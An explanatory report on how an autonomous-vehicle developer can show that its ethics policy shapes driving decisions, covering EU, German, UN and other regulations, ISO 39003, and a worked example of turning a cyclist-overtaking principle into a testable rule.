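# Showing that an autonomous vehicle follows its ethics policy, and what explainable driving decisions require

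## What an ethics policy for a self-driving vehicle is, and what it means to show that it is followed

A self-driving vehicle runs on an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is active. The developer of such a system may publish an ethics policy, a written statement of the principles its vehicles should follow towards people on the road. These principles tend to be short, such as "human life comes first" or "no one counts for less because of age". Showing that they shape what a vehicle does on a particular street, or checking that claim from outside the company, is much harder than publishing them, because a lot of software is involved in getting from a written principle to a steering command.

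### The parts of a driving system

A modular system divides driving among separate parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the road and the people on it (a cyclist, 30 metres ahead, moving at 18 km/h). Prediction estimates where each person will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses the vehicle's next path and speed, and control turns that choice into steering, acceleration and braking. Each part passes readable data to the next, so an engineer can check a log afterwards and see, for instance, that perception had detected the cyclist and that the planner had rejected a path to the left.

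ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), the guidance standard ISO 39003, divides the same work into six layers and places the ethical considerations mainly in the "behavioural decision" layer, which is roughly the planner. That seems right but incomplete, because a planner cannot protect a child whom perception has missed.

An end-to-end model instead uses one trained network to map sensor data to a driving path, with few or no readable steps between. Engineers don't have to write a clearance rule into it. The distance it keeps from a cyclist results from the driving examples and feedback used to train it.

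Either kind of system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. A developer's claim to follow a policy applies only within that domain. A shuttle that keeps to 30 km/h streets in daylight meets different people, at different speeds, from a vehicle that also uses country roads at night, so the same principle will require different behaviour from each.

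### What the policies say

Two European committee reports give examples of such principles. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen, chaired by a former constitutional judge, whose members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and a Catholic bishop. The transport ministry's (BMVI's) *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out the commission's twenty rules. The rules are principles, and Rule 12 calls for guidance on programming vehicles to be derived from them, made public and reviewed by a suitable independent body.

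Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property when harm is unavoidable. The members knew that this could have bad results, since damage to property might mean an oil spill from a tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. They adopted the rule anyway because it was technically feasible and they expected it to reduce harm in most cases.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, yet allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reasoned that nobody knows before a crash who will be in it, so programming that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including those it later fails to protect, much as a vaccination programme is. The members could not agree on what to do when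 several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. A developer who copies Rule 9 into its own policy therefore leaves that case unresolved.

The second report came from fourteen experts whom the European Commission had convened. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, made twenty recommendations, and several go further into everyday traffic than the German rules do:

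- No category of road user should run a higher risk of harm from automated vehicles than from a benchmark based on conventional driving. The test applies to each new model or update, so a good average across the fleet does not satisfy it (Recommendation 1).
- A vehicle may sometimes break a traffic rule for the sake of safety, but never for comfort or efficiency (Recommendation 4).
- Vehicles may behave differently around people who suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road. If cyclists turn out to be such a group, vehicles could slow down near them or give them more space, provided that total harm to other road users does not rise (Recommendation 5).

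The two reports are in slight tension over age. The German rule forbids distinctions by age in a crash, while Bonnefon and colleagues suggested extra caution around young children, whose movements are harder to predict. These are compatible, since the first concerns whom a vehicle may hit and the second concerns how much room it leaves. But a developer who has written only "no one counts for less because of age" has not told its engineers whether the software may estimate age at all.

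### Ordinary driving and the trolley problem

Nobody can drive at speed without some risk. As Goodall argued in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), either the vehicle or its programmer must therefore decide how much risk to accept for the vehicle itself and how much for the vehicles around it. Most of these decisions look too small to be moral. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) lists some of them, including where to sit within the lane, how much room to leave a pedestrian, and how far behind to follow. Software makes these decisions the same way on every trip, whereas a human driver makes them afresh each time, so a slight imbalance in the software's distribution of risk becomes an imbalance in crashes over enough kilometres.

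His best example is a patent for lane positioning. A vehicle in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and it edges towards the small car, presumably because a collision with the car would be less severe. This improves overall safety but shifts risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars, who did not agree to it.

A second patent, from Google, shows how a number can contain such a choice. A vehicle has stopped behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it must decide whether to move into the left lane to see better. For each bad event, the system multiplies a magnitude by a probability to get a penalty. A crash with a vehicle coming up in the left lane has magnitude 10,000 and probability 0.03%, which gives a penalty of 3. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has magnitude 100,000 and probability 0.001%, which gives 1.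 These figures are only illustrative, but someone has to choose figures like them, and that choice determines what, if anything, "human life comes first" means in practice. If the inventors had set the pedestrian's magnitude at a million, that penalty would have been 10, more than the penalty for the crash.

An ethics policy has to distribute delay among road users as well as risk. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists and sorted their answers into thirteen kinds of reason, including traffic law, fairness, comfort and trip time. One interviewee remarked that a vehicle required to take no risk might not move at all. Another warned that needless stopping and yielding disrupts traffic and frustrates other drivers. Asked about overtaking a cyclist, the specialists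 put safety first and were willing to bend traffic rules in some contexts. Twelve of the 18 were academics, and the researchers recruited the interviewees through their own networks and referrals, so the study is better evidence of which considerations exist than of how much weight the public would give each.

Public debate has mostly been about rarer situations. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) opens with the usual example, in which a person appears in front of a vehicle at the mouth of a tunnel, and the vehicle must either run her over or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. The trolley in the title comes from a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers who have written on the comparison disagree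 about whether it helps with real vehicles.

There is a decent case for testing a policy with trolley problems. Goodall is not enthusiastic about them, but grants that they bring out people's intuitions and expose bad policies early. For example, if a vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists and its policy is to minimise total harm, it will always hit the one wearing a helmet. Many people would find that unfair, and the developer can learn this without building anything. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers four arguments for ignoring these cases, including the claims that they will never happen and that they address the wrong question.

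The case against making trolley cases central is stronger, at least for anyone who wants evidence about a real vehicle. Himmelreich argues that, given technical limits, the assumptions behind these cases conflict with one another. A vehicle that perceives well enough to know exactly whom it will kill could probably have braked earlier. Trolley cases also have certain outcomes, whereas a real system might be 90% confident that a pedestrian is on the pavement, estimate a 70% chance that she runs out, and be 98% sure that its blind spot is clear. Answers about trams also don't apply directly to road vehicles. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, holds that a vehicle should not swerve if that puts others at risk, even if the bystander should divert the tram, because moral and legal responsibilities are distributed differently on the road.

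Both committees declined to prescribe what a vehicle should do in such crashes. The BMVI commission concluded that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Bonnefon and colleagues treated dilemmas as a limit case of risk management. They considered the vehicle's behavior in a dilemma acceptable by default if it had followed the principles throughout the run-up and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. On that view, the most important evidence is how the vehicle drove in the seconds and minutes before a crash. Developers can collect this evidence in ordinary driving, since a vehicle in a town may pass cyclists many times a day. The same experts warned that conclusive statistics on injuries and deaths may take decades.

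### The cyclist

For example, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h in a town comes up behind a cyclist while a car approaches in the opposite lane. The planner has three options: pass within the vehicle's own lane, leaving the cyclist 0.9 metres; pass across the centre line, leaving 1.6 metres; or slow down and wait about 8 seconds for the oncoming car to go by.

Probably nobody dies whichever option the vehicle takes, but the options affect people differently. The narrow pass puts the risk on the cyclist. The wide pass shifts part of it to the people in the oncoming car and the vehicle's own passengers. Waiting delays the passengers and the drivers behind them, and the cyclist may not like having a car behind her.

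"Human life comes first" weighs against the narrow pass, but it does not specify how much added risk from the oncoming car is acceptable in exchange for more clearance. Recommendation 5 supports giving the cyclist more space, provided this does not increase the total harm to others, so whether the wide pass is acceptable depends on how far away the oncoming car is. Under Recommendation 4, saving 8 seconds would not justify crossing a solid centre line, because it is a gain in efficiency.

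A simulation of a similar case shows how much can depend on details that no published policy would contain. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a vehicle behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal, with no oncoming traffic. They scored four manoeuvres from the standpoint of a policymaker who cared about lane rules, a driver who cared about time, and a cyclist who cared about safety and comfort. When each party's score counted for a third, the pass with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Other weights produced other rankings. The result shows that weighting every party equally, which sounds fair, can favour the manoeuvre that leaves the most vulnerable person the least room. It isn't evidence that cyclists want close passes, because the scoring formulas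 are the researchers' own simple constructions.

### Three separate questions

ISO distinguishes "driving behaviour", which the developer designs and programs into the machine, from "conduct", which is what happens when the machine applies that behaviour in the real world. Showing that a vehicle follows its ethics policy means establishing that the developer wrote a policy, that the policy influences the system's decisions, and that the vehicle's conduct on the road agrees with it.

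Publishing an ethics policy is weak evidence that the vehicle follows it. A company can publish "we protect vulnerable road users" while the engineers who tune the planner have never read it and set the clearance for cyclists to give a smooth ride. The engineers may also have read the policy and found nothing in it to help them choose between 0.9 and 1.6 metres. The connection is even harder to show with an end-to-end model, because there may be no line of code that could implement the principle. The developer would have to show that the principle affected the choice of training data or the feedback, and that the trained network drives differently as a result.

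A policy's influence on decisions does not guarantee the vehicle's conduct either. Suppose the policy leads the planner to aim for 1.6 metres, measured from the cyclist's perceived position. If perception places the cyclist 40 centimetres too far away, she gets only 1.2 metres, but the planner's log still records 1.6. She may also swerve round a pothole, or perception may misclassify her. Any of these can alter the vehicle's conduct without a fault in its designed behaviour.

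Conduct that agrees with the policy also does not show that the vehicle is following it. A vehicle may leave cyclists plenty of room because its training data came from considerate drivers, or because local traffic law requires it, even though the policy had no effect on its conduct. That may satisfy the cyclist, but it should not satisfy an assessor, because the agreement does not depend on the policy and the next software update could remove it without anyone noticing. Agreement in single cases can also mislead. In the lane-positioning example, each shift towards the small car looks harmless, and the unfairness appears only across millions of miles.

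An outsider can answer the first question by reading the developer's website, and could begin to answer the third with a roadside camera. Answering the second requires access to the software, or to tests and records that the developer holds.

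## What laws and standards ask a developer to show

In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of vehicle until an authority has certified that it meets the rules. During this process, called type approval, the authority can read confidential design documents, visit the engineers and choose its own tests, so it is better placed than any other outsider to find out whether an ethics policy influences the software. But the authority checks what the rules require, and most of the rules concern the total harm a vehicle causes, with only a few lines on who suffers it.

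### The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the type approval of driving systems that need no driver. It covers vehicles that operate within a predefined area or on a predefined route between fixed points, as well as automated valet parking. It would cover a robotaxi confined to one town, but not a private car that drives itself wherever its owner wants to go.

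Four points in Annex II, the list of performance requirements, resemble what developers put into ethics policies:

- The system must "give the highest priority to the protection of human life" (point 1.1.2(d)).
- If it cannot avoid putting one person or another at risk of death, it must not weight them by personal characteristics (point 2.1.1.1).
- It must not subordinate the lives of people outside the vehicle to the lives of people inside (point 2.1.1.2).
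- Its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are (point 2.1.2).

The version in force since 24 March 2026 keeps all four. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) created it by changing some definitions, a diagram and a paragraph on suppliers, and adding an annex on valet parking. The Commission has also begun to lift a cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with valet parking.

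Only the first of the four points belongs to the part of Annex II on ordinary traffic. The other three belong to the part on emergencies, so they don't clearly apply to a vehicle deciding how to pass a cyclist. The first point is hard to use because, taken literally, it would forbid all overtaking. The same list requires the system to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users and to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic, but it gives no figure for either. A developer could defend the 1.6-metre pass or the 8-second wait under this wording, and might even try to defend the 0.9-metre pass.

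The emergency clauses have gaps too. The regulation doesn't define "personal characteristics", so the developer has to work out how to ignore them while still taking account of vulnerability. The clause on people inside and outside the vehicle stops a developer from favouring a vehicle's passengers, but a vehicle that favoured pedestrians over its passengers would comply. The clause on vulnerability is the weakest of the four because it uses "should" where the other three use "shall".

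### What the authority examines

The manufacturer submits a documentation package, which the authority, or a technical service acting for it, verifies through "targeted spot checks and tests". These must establish that the documents satisfy Annex II and that the manufacturer has "actually implemented" the design and processes they describe. This requirement comes closest to testing whether a policy influences decisions. If the package says that the planner keeps 1.5 metres from cyclists, an assessor could ask to see where the software contains that figure, then watch the vehicle pass a dummy cyclist on a track. But because these are spot checks, the assessor might examine brake failures instead.

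The package must also list every input and sensed variable, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour" (ADS means automated driving system). For a modular system, this could be good evidence of whether the vehicle treats people differently based on personal characteristics. If perception estimates whether a pedestrian is a child and passes the estimate to the planner, an assessor can find that variable in the list and ask how the planner uses it in ordinary driving and in an emergency. If the list contains no variable for age or sex, the planner cannot directly weight people by them, although it could still do so indirectly through height or walking speed.

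This works much less well for an end-to-end model. Its inputs are camera images and other sensor data, and an assessor learns nothing from being told that images affect the path. If the network has learned to recognise children, that information is somewhere inside it, but a manufacturer could argue that the information is neither an input nor a sensed variable.

Other parts of the package cover decisions more broadly. The manufacturer must describe how the system makes decisions, show how it determined the software's logic during development, and analyse hazards, including those in the system's decisions about other road users. The most detailed analysis stays on the manufacturer's premises, where the authority may inspect it. The manufacturer must keep this analysis for ten years after production ends, but the regulation does not require it to publish the analysis, so a cyclists' association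 that wanted to compare a developer's published policy with its hazard analysis would have no right to see the latter.

The regulation also doesn't require assessors to know anything about ethics. They must be competent in two technical standards, ISO 26262 on faults in vehicle electronics and ISO/PAS 21448 on hazards that arise without any fault, and must be able to connect these with cybersecurity. The regulation's model assessment report has no heading for the four clauses, though an assessor may still examine them because all of Annex II is subject to assessment.

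### Whether the EU's ethical clauses have a test

The regulation contains precise tests for many dangerous situations. For example, a vehicle must avoid hitting a cyclist who is riding in the same direction and moves more than 30 centimetres into the vehicle's lane. At a speed difference of 30 km/h, this duty applies if the collision is at least 0.94 seconds away (a gap of about 8 metres) and the cyclist had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

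The 0.94 seconds follows from assuming that the vehicle starts to brake after 0.1 seconds, takes 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. A speed difference of 30 km/h is 8.3 metres per second. Dividing that by twice the braking rate gives 0.69 seconds, and adding the 0.1-second delay and half of the 0.3 seconds gives 0.94.

One of these assumptions settles an ethical question. Hard braking can throw a standing passenger to the floor, so if a car cuts in front of a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation assumes braking at only 2.4 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian or cyclist is in front, the assumed rate returns to 6. The vehicle should therefore accept more danger to its own passengers when the person at risk outside has no vehicle protecting them. The regulation doesn't link this figure to its clauses on vulnerability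 or on people outside the vehicle, but the figure shows that such a clause can lead to a number that testers can check on a track.

The tests for lane keeping, lane changes, collision avoidance, following and cut-ins do not cover the clauses on unavoidable harm. They use dummy pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, but never require the vehicle to endanger one person to spare another. The authority may test any requirement in Annex II, so it could add such a test, but it does not have to. A forced choice between two dummies on a track would be weak evidence, because it would show only one response to one arrangement. An assessor would probably learn more by inspecting the variables that the planner receives.

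The tests also give little evidence of how a vehicle distributes small risks. In one lane-keeping test, another vehicle is close beside the automated one, which passes if it stays in its lane and moves steadily. A system that always edges away from trucks and towards small cars, as in the patent that Goodall criticised, could pass this test every time.

The regulation gives overtaking little attention. Its table of example responses pairs a cyclist riding in the lane with "yield, follow" and doesn't mention passing. Traffic law provides a usable figure, since Annex II requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. In Germany, motor vehicles must leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in a town. The 0.9-metre pass is therefore illegal there regardless of the developer's policy, and an assessor can check this by measuring the gap. Bonnefon and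 colleagues had recommended a general exception for breaking a traffic rule in the interest of safety, but the regulation doesn't include one, so any exception has to come from national law.

### Total risk and who bears it

A manufacturer must show that its system causes no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar services and situations. The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. A vehicle that saved many passengers but killed slightly more cyclists than human drivers do could still meet such a target.

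The regulation limits this problem by requiring the comparison in each safety-relevant scenario as well as overall. When a vehicle meets a cyclist, most of the risk falls on the cyclist, so a vehicle that endangered cyclists more than human drivers do would probably fail the comparison for that scenario. The protection is still incomplete, because the manufacturer may add up the risks to occupants and to other road users within a scenario. Bonnefon and colleagues wanted a stricter test, with a comparison for each category of road user.

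The valet-parking annex gives the manufacturer an unusually explicit ethical choice. It defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking feature can detect and react to, and it leaves the manufacturer to specify the size. The authority then places an object of that size in front of the vehicle, for example behind a curve or at the end of a ramp, and the vehicle must stop. If a manufacturer declared an object the size of a six-year-old, passing the test would not show that the vehicle stops for a toddler. A reviewer could compare the declared size directly with an ethics policy that promises to protect children.

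### German road traffic law

Germany put similar principles into law a year before the EU regulation. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, sets conditions for vehicles that drive without a driver in a defined operating area. The accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as life, health or property, it must take their importance into account and put human life first. If every option puts lives at risk, it may not give some lives more weight than others because of personal characteristics.

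The statute closely follows Rules 7 and 9 of the German ethics commission. It forbids weighting people by personal characteristics but does not address whether the number of people at risk should count, a question on which the commission could not agree. It gives priority only to human life, so a developer has to decide how to weigh, for example, a broken leg against a burning warehouse.

The federal motor transport authority (the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, or KBA) decides on the operating permit, and an authority under state law separately approves the area where the vehicle may drive. The manufacturer must give the KBA a system description and a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the conditions of section 1e, including the ranking. A 2022 implementing ordinance sets out the procedure, in which the KBA works from the manufacturer's documents and from tests of the vehicle. Section 1e does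 not itself require a test of the ranking, so much depends on the declaration. Although the declaration has legal consequences, it is still the developer's own account of its software.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which countries agree on technical rules for vehicles, voted on two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Each country puts that regulation into effect through its own legal system.

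Regulation 185 was not yet binding in December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, records its adoption at the June session, but the regulation still had to complete a treaty procedure after that vote. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation would be adopted under the treaty and enter into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

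The UN rules have a wider scope than the EU regulation. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they start at Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, where the system drives in certain situations but a person must take over when asked. They also prescribe less about how to test. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the evidence under the global regulation as a combination of virtual, track and road testing. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers also need an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and must monitor and report on its performance after release.

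An approval authority reviews this material under Regulation 185. Under the global regulation, the reviewer depends on the country, and there may be no review before sale in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the safety case must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is more demanding than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

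Competent and careful drivers don't all drive alike, however, and the draft guidance leaves manufacturers to define "competent and careful". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposed text, which treats the phrase as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they determined its meaning and how they allowed for national differences. They may model a reference driver, define the behaviour expected of a good driver, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not favour any of these. The proposal was still a draft when the responsible working party was due to take it up in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

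This freedom lets a developer use its ethics policy in the safety case. The developer could argue that a careful driver gives a cyclist 1.5 metres of space or waits, cite its policy as the reason for choosing that standard, and then show that the vehicle meets it. But the comparison doesn't require this. The developer could instead define a careful driver purely by crash rates, and the safety case might then succeed without mentioning the policy.

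Published summaries of the UN rules describe safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring. They don't mention any counterpart to the EU's clauses on personal characteristics or on people outside the vehicle, but summaries this short could easily omit a single clause, so this is only weak evidence that the rules lack one. In any case, a developer with an approval under Regulation 185 should not present it as proof that its vehicle ignores age in an emergency. Such proof would need a specific requirement and submitted evidence that the vehicle meets it.

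### The United Kingdom, China and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The government must also monitor how far authorised vehicles meet the principles on the road and report on this every year. These reports could in time give outsiders better information than a certificate does. The Act doesn't rank people or interests in a crash, so any such ranking would have to come from the statement or later regulations. The government has planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

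China has kept its ethical guidance separate from its binding technical rules. In July 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology published advisory ethics guidelines for research and development in driving automation. Manufacturers don't need to pass a test under them to sell a vehicle. The mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists its publication date as 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

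The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls afterwards. In January 2026 NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, partly to decide how it might relate to future American rules. The agency's July 2026 plan concerns behavioural competencies, which are things a driving system must be able to do, such as yielding to a pedestrian. Competencies are well suited to testing, but a vehicle that can yield to a pedestrian may still leave cyclists too little room. A list of competencies helps with an ethics policy only if it includes the behaviour the policy promises.

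### Who has a right to an explanation

Most of the transparency and explanation requirements in the EU's AI Act don't apply directly to cars. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret, and it gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. But Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in products covered by certain older safety laws, including the type-approval laws for vehicles, from all but a few of the Act's provisions. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI used as a safety component. A transparency duty could therefore arrive through type approval, though the recitals of the Commission's amendment of March 2026 do not mention the AI Act.

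The individual right in Article 86 wouldn't help the cyclist either. It covers decisions based on systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. The annex also lists safety components in the management of road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that entry.

Data protection law is less clear-cut. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that showing how different data would have changed the result might be an acceptable way to provide it. This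 kind of explanation would suit the cyclist well, since it could tell her how much room the vehicle would have left if perception had placed her half a metre further out.

She would have trouble getting it. The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and a pass that frightens her but does not injure her probably does not qualify. The developer might also reply that it cannot identify her in its recordings and that the GDPR does not require it to collect more data to do so. Her case is stronger if the vehicle injures her, but a court would still have to accept that steering around a person counts as a decision about her under a law designed for records and profiles.

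An injured person may do better under product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant's experts would still have to turn evidence such as planner logs into an explanation.

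The firmest legal duty to explain is therefore owed to the approval authority. It covers how the system works in general and arises before the vehicle goes on sale. The European Commission's regulation adds some data recording about particular events, but gives road users no right to ask why the vehicle acted as it did.

### ISO 39003 as an assessment scheme

ISO's guidance includes a scheme for assessing ethics at four levels. The scheme covers whether a company's engineers know its ethics policy, which none of these laws requires a developer to show.

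At the highest level, an assessor examines the business as a whole. They check whether the company has an ethics framework, whether anyone on the board is responsible for it, and whether projects have money, time and specialists for it. They also check what the company demands of its suppliers, which matters if another firm wrote the planner. Below this is the part of the organisation that designs the vehicle's behaviour in traffic. There, the assessor examines how the company makes sure that engineers who aren't ethics specialists understand ethics.

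The other two levels are the specific development and implementation processes, and checks against ethical criteria after implementation. An assessment may cover only some of the four levels, as long as it states its limits. A company could commission a favourable report on its board and training courses that contains nothing about a vehicle, so it helps to read the scope of such a report before its conclusion.

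ISO also recommends that the assessor state which ethical framework the assessment uses, and accepts that this may differ from the one used in development. A developer that wants to show that its vehicle follows its own policy should therefore have the assessor use that policy, because a good result under another framework may only show that the vehicle follows that framework.

The most concrete part of the standard is the "driving action policy", an algorithmic statement that must be true before the vehicle may act. One such statement could be "The gap to the cyclist will be at least 1.5 metres", which would block the 0.9-metre pass. But ISO doesn't set the distance, or any other outcome. Two developers with opposite rules about cyclists could both follow the guidance, as long as each had considered the issue and documented its reasoning.

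A developer may also certify its own compliance. ISO does not require an outside assessor, but it notes that greater independence generally makes an assessment more objective. It asks internal assessors to explain how independent they are from the people who commissioned the work and those who deliver the product.

Despite its broader title, the standard applies only to Level 5 vehicles, which can drive themselves anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. Approval under the EU regulation is limited to a specific operational design domain, such as one district or route, so the systems it covers are Level 4 at most. The developer of a robotaxi for a single town can use the standard's four levels and driving action policies, but the vehicle is outside its formal scope.

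## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

Nobody can test whether a vehicle "puts human life first", because the phrase doesn't specify what to measure, but a tester can measure whether the vehicle left a cyclist 1.5 metres of space. The developer has to make several choices to get from the phrase to that figure, and the law settles only some of them. If the developer records each choice and the reason for it, an outsider can later object to a particular one.

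### From "human life comes first" to 1.5 metres

After choosing the principle, the developer lists the people it affects in this situation: the cyclist, the people in the oncoming car, the vehicle's own passengers and the drivers behind. A requirement written with only the cyclist in mind could send the vehicle into the path of the oncoming car.

The developer then needs something measurable to stand in for the principle. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) call this a proxy in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. Their example is a care robot that should respect its user's autonomy. The robot can't measure autonomy, but it can ask whether the user agrees to a call for help and recognise the answer. For the cyclist, the obvious proxy for safety is the sideways gap. But a pass at 50 km/h is more dangerous than one at 30 km/h with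 the same gap, so the developer could also limit the difference in speed. That limit can't be too low, because German law allows overtaking only at a substantially higher speed than that of the person ahead.

The threshold of 1.5 metres comes from the same law, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), the German road traffic regulations, which require 2 metres outside towns. The overtaking section doesn't specify which two points to measure between. *Halten Sie ausreichend Seitenabstand!*, a leaflet by the Saxon police (Polizei Sachsen), explains that bicycles sway and need at least a metre of room, and quotes a 2003 court ruling that adds the 1.5 metres to that room. If a bicycle is 60 centimetres wide and the metre is centred on it, the room extends 20 centimetres beyond each end of the handlebars. The vehicle would then have to stay at least 1.7 metres from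 the handlebars, and the 1.6-metre pass would be too close.

The threshold should apply to the real gap, because that is what protects the cyclist. If the perception system's estimate of her position can be off by 40 centimetres, the planner has to aim for 1.9 metres to be sure of leaving 1.5.

The 1.5-metre figure does not apply at a junction where cyclists have overtaken waiting vehicles on the right or stopped beside them. The developer may use this exception, but has a reason not to if it has promised in its policy to protect cyclists.

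Finally, the developer has to rank the requirement against others. In the example, the vehicle can leave 0.9 metres without crossing the centre line, so leaving 1.5 metres takes it 0.6 metres into the opposite lane. German law forbids this if the line is solid. Even if the line is broken, the driver must be able to see that the manoeuvre will not obstruct oncoming traffic at any point. *Sicher Radfahren*, a German district authority's brochure, states that drivers may not overtake where oncoming traffic leaves too little room for the required distance. The vehicle therefore has to stay behind the cyclist, for 8 seconds if it is waiting only for the oncoming car to pass, but possibly for a kilometre if the line is solid.

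Someone should be answerable for each of these choices. The board could answer for the principle, the head of safety for the proxy and the margin for perception errors, and the legal department for the measuring points and the junction exception. A named executive should answer for the ranking, because it delays passengers to protect someone who isn't a customer. Otherwise, when the fleet manager complains that the vehicles hold up traffic, an engineer may reduce the gap to 1.2 metres before anyone has decided that the policy allows it.

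The finished requirement might read:

> In towns, when the vehicle overtakes a cyclist, it leaves at least 1.5 metres between its outermost point and the cyclist's. If it cannot do so without crossing a solid line or obstructing oncoming traffic, it stays behind. It may cross the line only to avoid a collision, and only into clear space.

### Driving action policies

The simplest way to give software such a requirement is to write it as one of ISO's driving action policies, which are statements that must be true before the vehicle acts. For the cyclist, the statement could be "the predicted gap is at least 1.5 metres and the path does not cross a solid line". The software checks this for each path the planner proposes and discards any path that fails, so if the centre line is solid, the vehicle can only wait.

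This works well until every option makes the statement false. Suppose the line is broken, the vehicle is already passing with a gap of 1.6 metres, and the cyclist swerves 50 centimetres round a pothole. The gap is now 1.1 metres, so the statement is false whether the vehicle brakes, continues or moves left. The vehicle still has to do one of these things, and a statement that can only be true or false doesn't help it choose.

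### SLEEC rules and their "unless" clauses

SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, have a place for exceptions. The basic form is "when this happens, then do that", with an optional time limit and any number of "unless" clauses. A rule for the cyclist could be:

> when CyclistAhead then Follow
> unless passIsLawful then Overtake
> unless collisionImminent then AvoidCollision

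The order of the clauses matters. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the rule format in which the last "unless" clause whose condition is true takes effect. If the developer swapped the two clauses above, a vehicle in the middle of a lawful pass would keep overtaking even with a collision imminent. The paper also attaches ethical principles to each clause, so a reviewer can see which value takes priority. Its care robot encourages a patient to finish an exercise for health reasons, but after one attempt it asks what the patient wants, putting the patient's autonomy first.

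Because the rules have an exact form, software can check them for contradictions. One rule for Calinescu and colleagues' care robot requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call when someone is lying on the floor, but if the person has not agreed to a call, the robot must make no call for several minutes. If the alarm sounds during that ban, the robot cannot obey both rules. A model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of events, finds this conflict. The developer can resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute.

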